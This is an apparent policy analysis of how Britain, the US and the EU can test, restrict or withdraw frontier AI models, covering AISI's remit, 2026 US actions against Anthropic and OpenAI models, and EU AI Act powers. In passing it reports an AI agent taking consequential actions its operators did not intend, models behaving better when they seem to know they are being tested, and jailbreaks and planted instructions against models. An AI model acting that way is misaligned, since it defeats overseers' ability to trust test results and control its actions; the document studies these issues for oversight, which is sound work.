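Rishi Sunak's government set up AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. According to Rough, ministers at the time took AI safety to mean preventing and mitigating accidental or deliberate harms from AI. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, their founding paper, gave it the mission of minimising "surprise" from rapid advances in AI, and growth was not part of that mission. Ministers wanted it to test models for abilities that could help someone do harm, effects on society (including biased outputs), weak safeguards, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer effectively constrain what a system does.

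On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then science secretary, announced in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute (AISI). The US institute also dropped "Safety" from its name four months later. Crime and national security became more prominent in AISI's work. It gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, to study problems such as AI-made images of child sexual abuse, and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. Its remit no longer covered bias, and Kyle also ruled out work on freedom of speech, which had not been one of the four subjects in 2023.

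AISI would keep testing whether models could help people make chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Its remit still included loss of control, although the press release does not mention it. Ten days later Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that Britain must not ignore this.

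Kyle's main reason for the new name was that it better described what the team had always done. Other parts of the department handled bias, for example by supporting technical ways to reduce it. Kyle also argued that Britain could not get rich from AI unless it mitigated the risks. According to the press release, a revitalised AISI would raise public confidence in AI and "drive its uptake across the economy".

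This economic aim does not require AISI's scientists to weigh a developer's lost sales against a danger, so on its face it does not change their threshold for a warning. How it applies to bad news is less clear. If AISI exists partly to raise confidence, a finding that frightens people could look like a failure, even though people have little reason to trust a test that no model ever fails.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected to the narrower scope. Its associate director, Michael Birtwhistle, was "deeply concerned" that ministers had explicitly cut bias from AISI's work, and he saw no clear plan to deal with it elsewhere (Say, *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*). If a model treated Black job applicants unfairly but was of no use to criminals, AISI would have little reason to warn about it. Kyle's assurance that others were dealing with bias looks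 weaker since September 2026, when the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* described the law on AI as "patchy and confused" and found that no single body coordinated AI regulation.

Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the American research group AI Now Institute, worried more about lenient testing. Khlaaf warned that officials acting in the name of security might examine models superficially and pass them before they were ready, and wanted evaluators kept apart from industry partnerships. Kyle's press release gave some grounds for this worry, because the government also used it to announce an agreement with Anthropic, whose models AISI tests, to explore how its assistant Claude could improve public services and help the economy grow. However, a different unit of the department was responsible for the agreement, and Khlaaf gave no example of AISI passing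 a model that it should have failed.

### Did the tests change?

AISI's later work suggests that the new name changed its tests very little. The results it published in May 2024, before the renaming, already concentrated on cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, autonomous agents and safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 covered the same subjects and gave loss of control its own section. The report also covered political persuasion and the use of chatbots for emotional support, which have little to do with security in the usual sense.

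AISI continued its work on cyberattacks and autonomy in 2026. Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament in September that in tests AISI published in May, the length of cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. Over the summer AISI also reported an incident of its own, in which an AI agent took consequential actions that its operators had not intended.

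AISI may have moved people from other subjects to crime without its publications showing it. Had it kept its old name, it might have studied loss of control even more, because models became much more autonomous in these years. Bias is the clearest loss on paper, but it was never prominent in the tests AISI published.

### The testing law that never came

In November 2024 Kyle said that a planned law would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not direct from day to day. Kyle expected to legislate within a year, but the government let the plan lapse. Even with everything Kyle promised, AISI could still have been unable to block a model's release, because a duty to submit a model for testing is much weaker than a requirement to get permission to release it.

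*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that by the autumn of 2026 Narayan was unwilling to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Narayan argued that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacked the data centres and energy to build it and copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier model. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, replied that this overstated the law. A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a civil claim from the owners, but the law does not forbid training. Even if Narayan were right, the argument would cover only models trained in Britain, and most of the leading ones come from the US and China.

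Narayan sounded readier to act on 12 October. In a speech at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and called public safety a "non-negotiable priority", but did not revive Kyle's plan.

Because AISI has no legal right to test models, its access depends on the consent of developers and, in practice, of the US government. In May 2026 a minister told MPs that AISI had worked with all the frontier companies before they released their models, including Anthropic on its Mythos model (debate reproduced by Westminster Brief). In September the White House asked the companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). A legal right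 to test would have given Britain grounds to insist on access, though an American company facing conflicting demands might well have obeyed its own government.

### Who does the institute answer to?

Andy Burnham's new government disbanded the science department in July 2026, and peers pressed ministers about their strategy and funding for AI and science (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*). The business department is now the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

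It is harder to establish which part of government AISI now belongs to. When its directors published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) on 30 November, AISI's website still described it as part of the abolished department. Narayan's October statement to Parliament came from the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of government, while the speech on the same day came from both the Cabinet Office and the business department. Neither document makes clear which of the two departments employs AISI's scientists.

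If AISI sits in the business department, the ministry that seeks investment from AI companies also runs the body that tests their models. Some people feared a similar arrangement for Britain's nuclear inspectors if they moved under the energy department. The Cabinet Office has no industry to promote, but it is close to a prime minister who wants growth as well as safety. Becoming an arm's-length body would have given AISI some protection from either department.

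### Two powers in the cyber bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which tightens security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, comes closest to giving ministers power over AI models. In August 2026 ministers proposed a power to stop companies in critical sectors from using a particular technology supplier on national security grounds. They could order a company to stop buying from the supplier, restrict its products, or disable what it had already installed (Martin, 2026, *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*). They adapted this from the powers they had used against Huawei equipment in mobile networks.

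On 12 October, Narayan told Parliament that ministers were considering how the bill could deal with near misses and with the risk of losing control of AI systems. On 19 October, the government tabled an amendment intended to help it understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from happening again, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Ministers plan to set the details in secondary legislation after consulting industry, so much of the amendment's effect is undecided.

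Smith explains that the clause might reach a foreign developer if an energy company or a data centre uses its model, because the developer could then count as a critical supplier and face the clause's testing powers. Smith objects that Britain has no general-purpose model of its own and needs quick access to American and Chinese ones, partly to defend itself. In October, for example, somebody used OpenAI's tools to find a flaw in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. This argument is as much about safety as competitiveness, so even a regulator with no economic aim would have to take it seriously.

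Neither power would let anyone hold back the release of the doubtful model in the earlier example. According to Smith, the October clause would let officials demand more than ten days of testing, but only once an essential service was using the model or seemed likely to. Under the August power, a minister could keep the model out of hospitals and power stations, but the developer could still sell it to everyone else.

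Under the August power, ministers would not have to name the supplier in public or send it a copy of the order. A supplier that does not know about a ban would struggle to sue over it, so officials would have less reason to avoid a borderline refusal than they do under the growth duty. But nobody outside government could check whether the evidence justified a ban, or whether ministers had decided against one for commercial reasons.

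The bill was not yet law at the start of December. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November and that the Lords were due to examine the Commons' changes on 7 December. The bill would also require companies to report serious incidents within 24 hours, and in more detail within 72 hours. If AI agents caused some of those incidents, the reports would show how models behave in ordinary use, which a short test before release leaves uncertain.

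### The committee's case for a power to stop

*Guardrails for growth*, published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November, contains the fullest proposal for a real power to refuse a model. The MPs identified ten gaps in the British framework and made recommendations on each.

| Gap | Consequence for a model of doubtful safety |
|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk | Officials have no agreed standard for judging a test result |
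| Legal access to models | The developer can decline to share the model |
| Independent verification | Officials may have to rely on the developer's claims |
| Controls on training and internal use | The model could do harm before its release |
| Safety evidence before release | The developer need not show that the model is safe |
| Mandatory incident reporting | Officials may never hear of earlier warnings |
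| Power to restrict or halt deployment | Nobody can act on a bad result |
| Safeguards for irreversible release | Nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded |
| Liability and redress | Victims may struggle to get compensation |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Staff who know of a danger may keep quiet |

The two gaps that matter most for the burden of proof are the lack of a power to halt deployment and the lack of a requirement for safety evidence before release. The power would probably leave the burden on the government, while the requirement would put it on the developer. The committee wants both introduced, along with a wider legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

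Others in Parliament had already asked for stronger powers. In September, peers called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). The same month, the human rights committee proposed a new oversight body, which Woollacott (2026) describes as one "with teeth" in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. It would cover the whole AI supply chain and look at discrimination, which AISI no longer does.

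The business committee's summary places decisions about acceptable risk with the government, accountable to Parliament and informed by Britain's research institutions. This suggests that AISI would keep supplying evidence while somebody else decided. The summary does not propose making AISI the regulator, or name another body for the job. One good reason to separate the roles is that developers may show more to scientists who cannot punish them, and the MPs want to protect AISI's voluntary cooperation with the companies as well as strengthen the law. However, a separate regulator would need people who could judge AISI's findings, and AISI already employs many of the few experts in government who can.

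The committee's economic case for safety rests mainly on public trust, but the MPs also hope that Britain can sell AI assurance, the testing and checking of AI systems, abroad. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the industry now contributes more than £1 billion a year and 12,500 jobs, and cite a government estimate that it could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. They want AISI to help British assurance firms grow, but accept that ministers would have to widen its remit and that AISI must not overstretch its technical staff.

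Unlike most growth aims, this one would give AISI an economic reason to favour demanding rules, because assurance firms sell more when the law requires more tests. Its effect on decisions about a particular model is less certain, since developers would presumably pay for many of the tests and are more likely to return to a firm that passes their models.

### A warning and the Prime Minister's answer

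AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham on 29 November that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. They said they were highly uncertain but believed that, on the current course, "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to ...". Burnham read the passage to a committee of senior MPs the next day, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). AISI published the letter at his request.

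Burnham answered with four principles for an international agreement. People must keep control of AI and be able to step in when it goes wrong; developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts must be able to check how developers manage risks; and AI must be a force for good. He hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on this basis during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). AISI will first publish details of proposed international standards. At home, Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI's opportunities and risks, and the Budget added £500 million for testing frontier models and cyber defence.

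None of this allows anyone to refuse a model. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, so they can still decline. Byrne, who chairs the business committee, asked him whether the companies would accept his principles, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence. Burnham replied that he had been speaking to the companies directly and that some people in the industry wanted governments to intervene.

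The letter is some evidence that AISI can still speak openly despite the growth language of 2025. Its directors gave an unwelcome warning about the whole industry, and the Prime Minister published it. But a general warning doesn't delay any company's product, and Burnham was already planning to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda. Advising against the release of one company's model a week before launch would be a harder test of AISI's independence.

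### Would a new AI regulator have a growth duty?

The general growth duty would not automatically apply to a new AI regulator. But if Parliament gave AISI or another body the power to stop a model, ministers could add that power to the list of functions the duty covers. They probably would, given their plans to strengthen the duty. Parliament could prevent this by excluding the regulator in the Act that created it, or could give the regulator separate aims, as it did for the Information Commissioner's Office.

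The growth duty could apply to frontier AI sooner if ministers gave the cyber bill's new AI powers to existing regulators. The Information Commissioner, to whom digital service companies would report incidents, already has the duty, and so does Ofgem, the energy regulator. If an official at either regulator wanted a developer to run more tests, they would have to consider whether the demand was needed and proportionate. A minister who used the August power to ban that developer's model from power stations would not have to consider growth unless ministers had added that power to the list.

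## How does the US combine AI leadership with the power to hold back a model?

Unlike Britain, the United States has got AI companies to hold back frontier models, although Congress has never passed a law for that purpose. In June 2026, officials restricted models from two American companies, two weeks apart. Their administration opposes AI regulation and wants American AI to dominate the world, so these decisions are some of the best evidence of how a government with that aim treats a model it has doubts about.

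### From the Safety Institute to CAISI

CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, began under President Biden in November 2023, after an executive order calling for "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) lists the institute's aims as developing scientific benchmarks for risk, promoting good practice and guiding responsible innovation, so innovation was part of its job from the start. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the institute's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release.

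The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), issued on 3 June, gave CAISI a new purpose. Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations", and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. CAISI would keep testing models under voluntary agreements. It would also "evaluate and enhance" American innovation, help ensure "U.S. dominance" of international AI standards, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

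People disagreed about how much the institute had changed. MacKenzie published a statement in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that its core mission was continuing under a new name. Carvao (2025), writing at Harvard, saw the emphasis move from safety to secure innovation. Both could be right, since the institute could run the same tests for a different reason.

The instruction about foreign regulation seems most likely to affect what CAISI says in public. If its testers found a flaw in an American model, European officials could use the finding to restrict that model. In his statement, Lutnick does not ask CAISI to hide anything, and a restriction based on a proven flaw would be hard to call "unnecessary". But CAISI could easily omit a doubtful result, such as an odd remark in a model's reasoning during a ten-day test, from a published report.

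### What counts as a "demonstrable" risk?

When testing models, CAISI is to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The words "focus" and "such as" leave room for other subjects, so the word "demonstrable" matters more than the list. Testers can demonstrate a cyber risk by having a model break into a practice network, but it would be much harder to demonstrate that a model will resist its operators' control once it is running a company's computers.

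The case for worrying about loss of control rests partly on theory, such as the argument that a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off. It also rests on early signs, such as models that behave better when they seem to know someone is testing them. An official who read "demonstrable" strictly could disregard both.

The doubtful model from the first section sometimes seemed to know that it was being tested. On a strict reading, the testers have demonstrated no risk and have nothing to warn about. On a looser reading, they have shown that their own results may be unreliable, which is a reason to ask for more time. Under the strict reading, anyone who thinks the model is dangerous has to prove it by producing the danger in a laboratory.

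There are decent reasons to insist on demonstration. A unit as small as CAISI cannot investigate every imaginable danger, and a developer can more easily fix a flaw that testers have demonstrated than answer a general worry. The requirement also gives companies some protection from officials who dislike them.

However, Lutnick did not apply it evenly. CAISI is to look for "potential" vulnerabilities and "the possibility of backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" in AI made by America's adversaries. People also fear hidden misbehaviour from an American model that recognises when it is being tested, but the statement mentions covert behaviour only in adversaries' systems.

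### DeepSeek against the Americans

CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, in September 2025. The evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all of them, and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity. One of the American models cost 35% less on average for similar performance.

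The differences in security were larger. When testers made openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of them and the American models with 8%. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely than the American ones to obey malicious instructions that an attacker had planted in their work. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party four times as often as the American models did.

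These results would help a bank choose between suppliers, and they give it good reason to be wary of DeepSeek. They are less useful for deciding whether to release a model. A compliance rate of 8% is far lower than 94%, but it might still be too high for a model that can write working cyberattacks. The price comparison has nothing to do with danger. Lutnick presented the evaluation as a reason not to rely on foreign AI. A body that does this kind of work well could get used to asking whether an American model is better than a Chinese one, when the more important question is whether the American model is safe enough.

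### The June 2026 order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. President Trump responded on 2 June with an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order credits America's success to its refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation", and sets up a way for officials to see powerful models early.

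The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and the defence of secret networks, assesses models' cyber abilities with a classified benchmark. Its director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in this part authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

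The order has no rule for what happens if officials find something alarming during the 30 days. Its benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The Congressional Research Service warns of further gaps if big developers decline to take part or the review is too short to find the risks. It also sees a continuing shift from AI safety, such as aligning systems with human values, to AI security. The order does not mention CAISI, although the head of CAISI's parent agency is among the officials the NSA and others must consult.

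*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that a mandatory system, which the order rules out, would need a benchmark for dangerous abilities. Commerce Department officials acted without waiting for the benchmark.

### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national use Fable 5, which it had recently released to the public, or the related Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners living in the US and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not separate foreign nationals from its American customers at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains.

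Lutnick had not ordered Anthropic to cut off Americans. A company that could check its users' nationality might have complied and kept selling at home, which makes export control an odd way to deal with a model that Americans could also misuse.

On 26 June Lutnick let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, while reserving the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). Four days later he dropped the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the company had added more safeguards. Lutnick said that officials had spent the two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). He seems to have meant more than repairing one safeguard, but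 a developer could not tell from that word what it would have to do next time.

### What test did Commerce apply?

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation under the Act also lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence if there is an "unacceptable risk" that a product will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick's letter warned of that risk, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, which cited a copy seen by Reuters. Officials do not have to show that anybody has misused the product or tried to, so this test is much easier to meet than "demonstrable risks".

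It is doubtful that the regulation applied to Fable. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that it concerns particular countries, while the letter restricted all foreigners and did not explain which military uses the models made possible. The article also questions whether Anthropic was exporting anything, since a customer abroad sends a question and gets an answer but never sees the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The department might reply that a rival can collect enough answers to train a copy, a technique called distillation. But according to Mayer Brown, the department had said in three published opinions since 2009 that using software remotely was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to give it power over remote access.

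A customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June. The Act exempts most decisions made under it from the usual judicial review of federal agencies, so a challenger generally has to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. A British regulator that refused a model would have to defend its reasoning in much more detail.

Most of what is public about the evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing it down. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which the company said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. It added that American and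 British government testers and others had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a jailbreak that worked broadly.

Mayer Brown, relying on press reports, gives a more serious account, in which another US company had told senior officials that researchers could bypass the safeguards and unlock abilities such as finding unknown vulnerabilities and writing working code to exploit them. If Anthropic's account is right, the decision was probably a false refusal, because the government took Fable from hundreds of millions of people to remove an ability that hackers could get elsewhere. But a cautious official had good reason to act quickly and check afterwards if Mayer Brown's account is right. The government could have settled much of this disagreement by publishing a technical summary.

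In a letter, four members of the House, two from each party, requested the standards and "evidentiary thresholds" behind the decision (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). They also asked whether the department had tested rival models against the same standard, whether it had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem, and what would persuade it to restore access. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global (2026)).

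Once the letter arrived, Anthropic in practice bore the burden of proof, since it had to satisfy officials before it could offer the models again. Anthropic objected that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". That is a company's prediction about its own industry, but if perfect resistance to jailbreaks is impossible, as Anthropic also said, a rule that one narrow jailbreak justifies withdrawal would justify withdrawing every model.

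### A request to OpenAI

On 26 June OpenAI announced that it would release its new GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Officials had requested the limited release, and OpenAI agreed without being ordered to. It said such a process should not become the "long-term default", according to RANE (2026), a risk consultancy. By 8 July the government had approved a general launch.

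Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that OpenAI could hardly have refused, having just seen what happened to Anthropic. From the right, Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) similarly contends that the June order had really set up a compulsory approval system from the beginning. On this view, the written disclaimer of licensing describes the order accurately but is misleading about the government, because officials can get the same result by making a request to companies that remember 12 June.

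Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, wrote again in October about the White House's unpublished testing framework. It was still unclear which models the framework covered, who could read it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose testers had lost access for 17 days in September. Developers outside the process cannot prepare evidence to meet a secret threshold, and nobody can check whether officials apply it equally to every company.

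### Which dangers does national advantage cover?

An official who wants the country to stay ahead will care most about dangers that help its rivals. Suppose delaying either of two models for a month would cost the US $1 billion of its lead over China. The first model has a 2% chance of helping Chinese spies steal secrets worth $100 billion, an expected loss of $2 billion, so the official holds it back. The second has a 2% chance of causing an accident that does $100 billion of damage in each country. The accident would not change the lead, so an official who counted only the lead would release the model, although Americans stand to lose just as much.

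What the US government did in 2026 fits this pattern fairly well, though real officials are less single-minded. It acted quickly against models that were good at hacking, on evidence it did not publish. Its benchmark measures hacking ability, and the regulation Lutnick cited concerns foreign military intelligence. The government had no comparable benchmark for dangers such as loss of control, and its testing centre had instructions to concentrate on what it could demonstrate. So the refusal threshold looks low for security risks that involve an adversary and higher for other risks.

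The pattern has other possible causes. Hacking was the ability that had improved most alarmingly that spring, and the Center for American Progress, a strong critic of Trump, accepts that another administration might have acted similarly. Export law is also meant to keep things from foreigners, so officials who used it had to describe the danger in those terms, whatever worried them most. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department regularly uses such private letters where an export might contribute to weapons of mass destruction, so the law could also cover a model that helps people make pathogens. It would be much harder to apply to a model that might deceive its American operators.

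Anthropic's dispute with the government makes the June decision even harder to interpret. The Department of Defense had designated the company a "supply chain risk" in February, and Just Security reports speculation that officials had singled it out. The request to OpenAI, which had no such dispute, is weak evidence against this. But OpenAI received a much milder request, for a limited launch instead of a sudden withdrawal.

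National advantage can be a reason to approve a model even when it poses security risks. RANE warns that restrictions on American models could slow innovation and help Chinese developers win abroad. The four House members also noted that businesses and public agencies use these models to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Both models were available again within three weeks, and Lutnick may have felt this pressure from the start. An administration that wants to lead in AI may have trouble keeping a model blocked, even if it was quick to block it.

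*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by December a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors. The government's concerns may therefore have broadened, depending on what the auditors have to look for.

### Three proposals in Congress

By December 2026, members of Congress had made three main proposals to give the government a proper legal power to block dangerous models. Each would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations of advanced models. The table uses the comparison by Hashim and colleagues, except for the last column, which is an inference from how each system would work.

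| Proposal | Who tests | How the government could stop a model | Likely burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | A power to block, but no binding federal safety standards | Government |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | By withholding the approval that every advanced model would need | Developer |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | By enforcing safety standards, or blocking a model that seems unacceptably dangerous | Developer on the standards, government on a block |

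The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan bill with both economic and protective aims. Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said it would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and ensure that the country "remains the global leader in AI" (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). It would also have replaced a patchwork of state rules with a national standard. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has since revised it so that stronger state laws would survive, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Without a binding standard that a developer could fail, officials who wanted to block a model would probably have to argue that it was dangerous.

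Democratic senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. According to the announcement, reproduced by Targeted News Service, the bill is meant to oversee the most advanced and "most dangerous" AI development. A model could not go on sale without approval, so a developer with inconclusive evidence would normally have to wait, as a drug company does. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect formalise the current administration's approach. Developers would at least know in advance that they needed permission.

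The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, who released an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally and before release. CAISI could also make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. That would be a big change for a body told in 2025 to focus on demonstrable risks, because the case for limiting the speed of progress rests largely on dangers that have not yet been shown to exist.

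Hashim and colleagues mention no duty to weigh competitiveness in any of the three, but their comparison is short and could easily have omitted one. Giving the power to the Commerce Department may add an economic aim anyway, because federal law charges the department with fostering and promoting American commerce. The official who could block a model would also be responsible for the success of the company selling it. In 1974 Congress took reactor safety away from an agency with a similar conflict. But the Commerce Department already restricts exports that American companies would like to sell, and in June 2026 its secretary acted against one of the country's most valuable AI developers.

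Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, but the secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would begin almost immediately. Until the safety standards were in place, the secretary would have clear legal authority to do what Lutnick did in June, but there would still be no published threshold for using it.

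## Has the push to simplify EU law weakened enforcement of the AI Act?

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to order a frontier model off the European market under a published law, a kind of power that Congress is still debating. In the two years before that date, companies, governments and a prominent adviser pressed the Commission to make EU law simpler and cheaper to follow. Lawmakers responded by postponing or trimming many parts of the AI Act, but they left the powers over frontier models almost unchanged. It is unclear whether the Commission will use them, because it has few staff to gather evidence and also has to consider Europe's economy.

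### A purpose with several parts

Article 1 of the AI Act combines economic and protective aims in a single purpose. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, restates that purpose. It mentions the single market first, then "ensuring" a high level of protection and "supporting" innovation. Unlike the British Parliament, which formally ranked its banking supervisor's aims, EU lawmakers did not formally rank these.

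The Act's opening words put the single market first partly because the EU has no general power to regulate safety and instead passed the Act under a treaty article that allows it to remove differences between national rules. The same article requires the Commission to aim for a high level of protection in proposals that concern health or safety. The opening words are therefore weaker evidence of lawmakers' priorities than similar words would be in a British or American mandate.

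A developer fighting a ban could still argue that it would harm innovation, because EU judges interpret articles in light of a law's purposes. The Commission could reply that the Act aims to ensure protection but only to support innovation. The Commission's argument is probably stronger, since EU courts have ranked health above economic interests in other fields.

### From a question to a recall

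The strongest powers concern general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* reproduces the definition of this risk, which is specific to highly capable models and significantly affects the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because they could do widespread harm. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from hackers.

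The Commission would normally begin by asking the developer for documents and other information under Article 91. If the answers don't show whether the developer has complied, or if officials want to investigate a systemic risk, they can demand access to the model under Article 92 and evaluate it themselves or appoint independent experts to do so.

In the official consolidated text of the AI Act, *Article 93* lets the European Commission act on evaluation results. "Where necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request that a developer reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It may also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Officials can first hold talks with the developer and make its promises binding, much as the British competition regulator accepts remedies from merging companies.

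A developer that ignores one of these requests risks a fine under Article 101. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

None of this amounts to a licensing system, because a developer can still release a model without asking permission. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate a model before its release. However, the Act generally exempts research and testing before a launch, so the Commission's powers are least certain when stopping a model would do the most good.

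Suppose the developer of the doubtful model from the first section planned to launch it in Europe. The Commission has to show that the test results are worrying, and inconclusive tests alone would probably not be a "serious and substantiated concern". But they would give the Commission good reason to run its own evaluation, which might find one. The developer has to show that it assessed the risks properly, as Article 55 requires, and the Commission could argue that the developer broke this duty because ten days of outside testing were too few.

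The wording of Article 93 complicates both arguments. It expressly lets the Commission demand compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which mostly concern paperwork, but does not mention Article 55. It also requires a "serious and substantiated concern" before the Commission can demand risk reduction, but not before it can demand a recall, so the harsher measure seems to need less evidence. Judges would be unlikely to accept that reading, because EU law requires public bodies to choose the least restrictive measure that works. Until a court decides, cautious lawyers may advise the Commission to wait for strong evidence before demanding a recall.

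### How competitiveness became the priority

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on European competitiveness that the Commission had requested. Draghi found that Europe was poorer than the US mainly because it was less productive, and that much of the productivity gap came from technology. He counted around 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. He called the aims of the AI Act commendable, but warned that its complexity and its overlaps with data protection law could hold back European developers. He thought the EU could not avoid a trade-off between strong safeguards imposed in advance and lighter rules that encourage investment.

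The AI Act cannot have caused the gap that Draghi described, because it had entered into force less than six weeks before he published and companies did not yet have to comply with any of it. Draghi also blamed scarce risk capital, expensive energy and a single market divided by national rules. His point about the Act was a forecast about burdens on European companies, few of which build frontier models.

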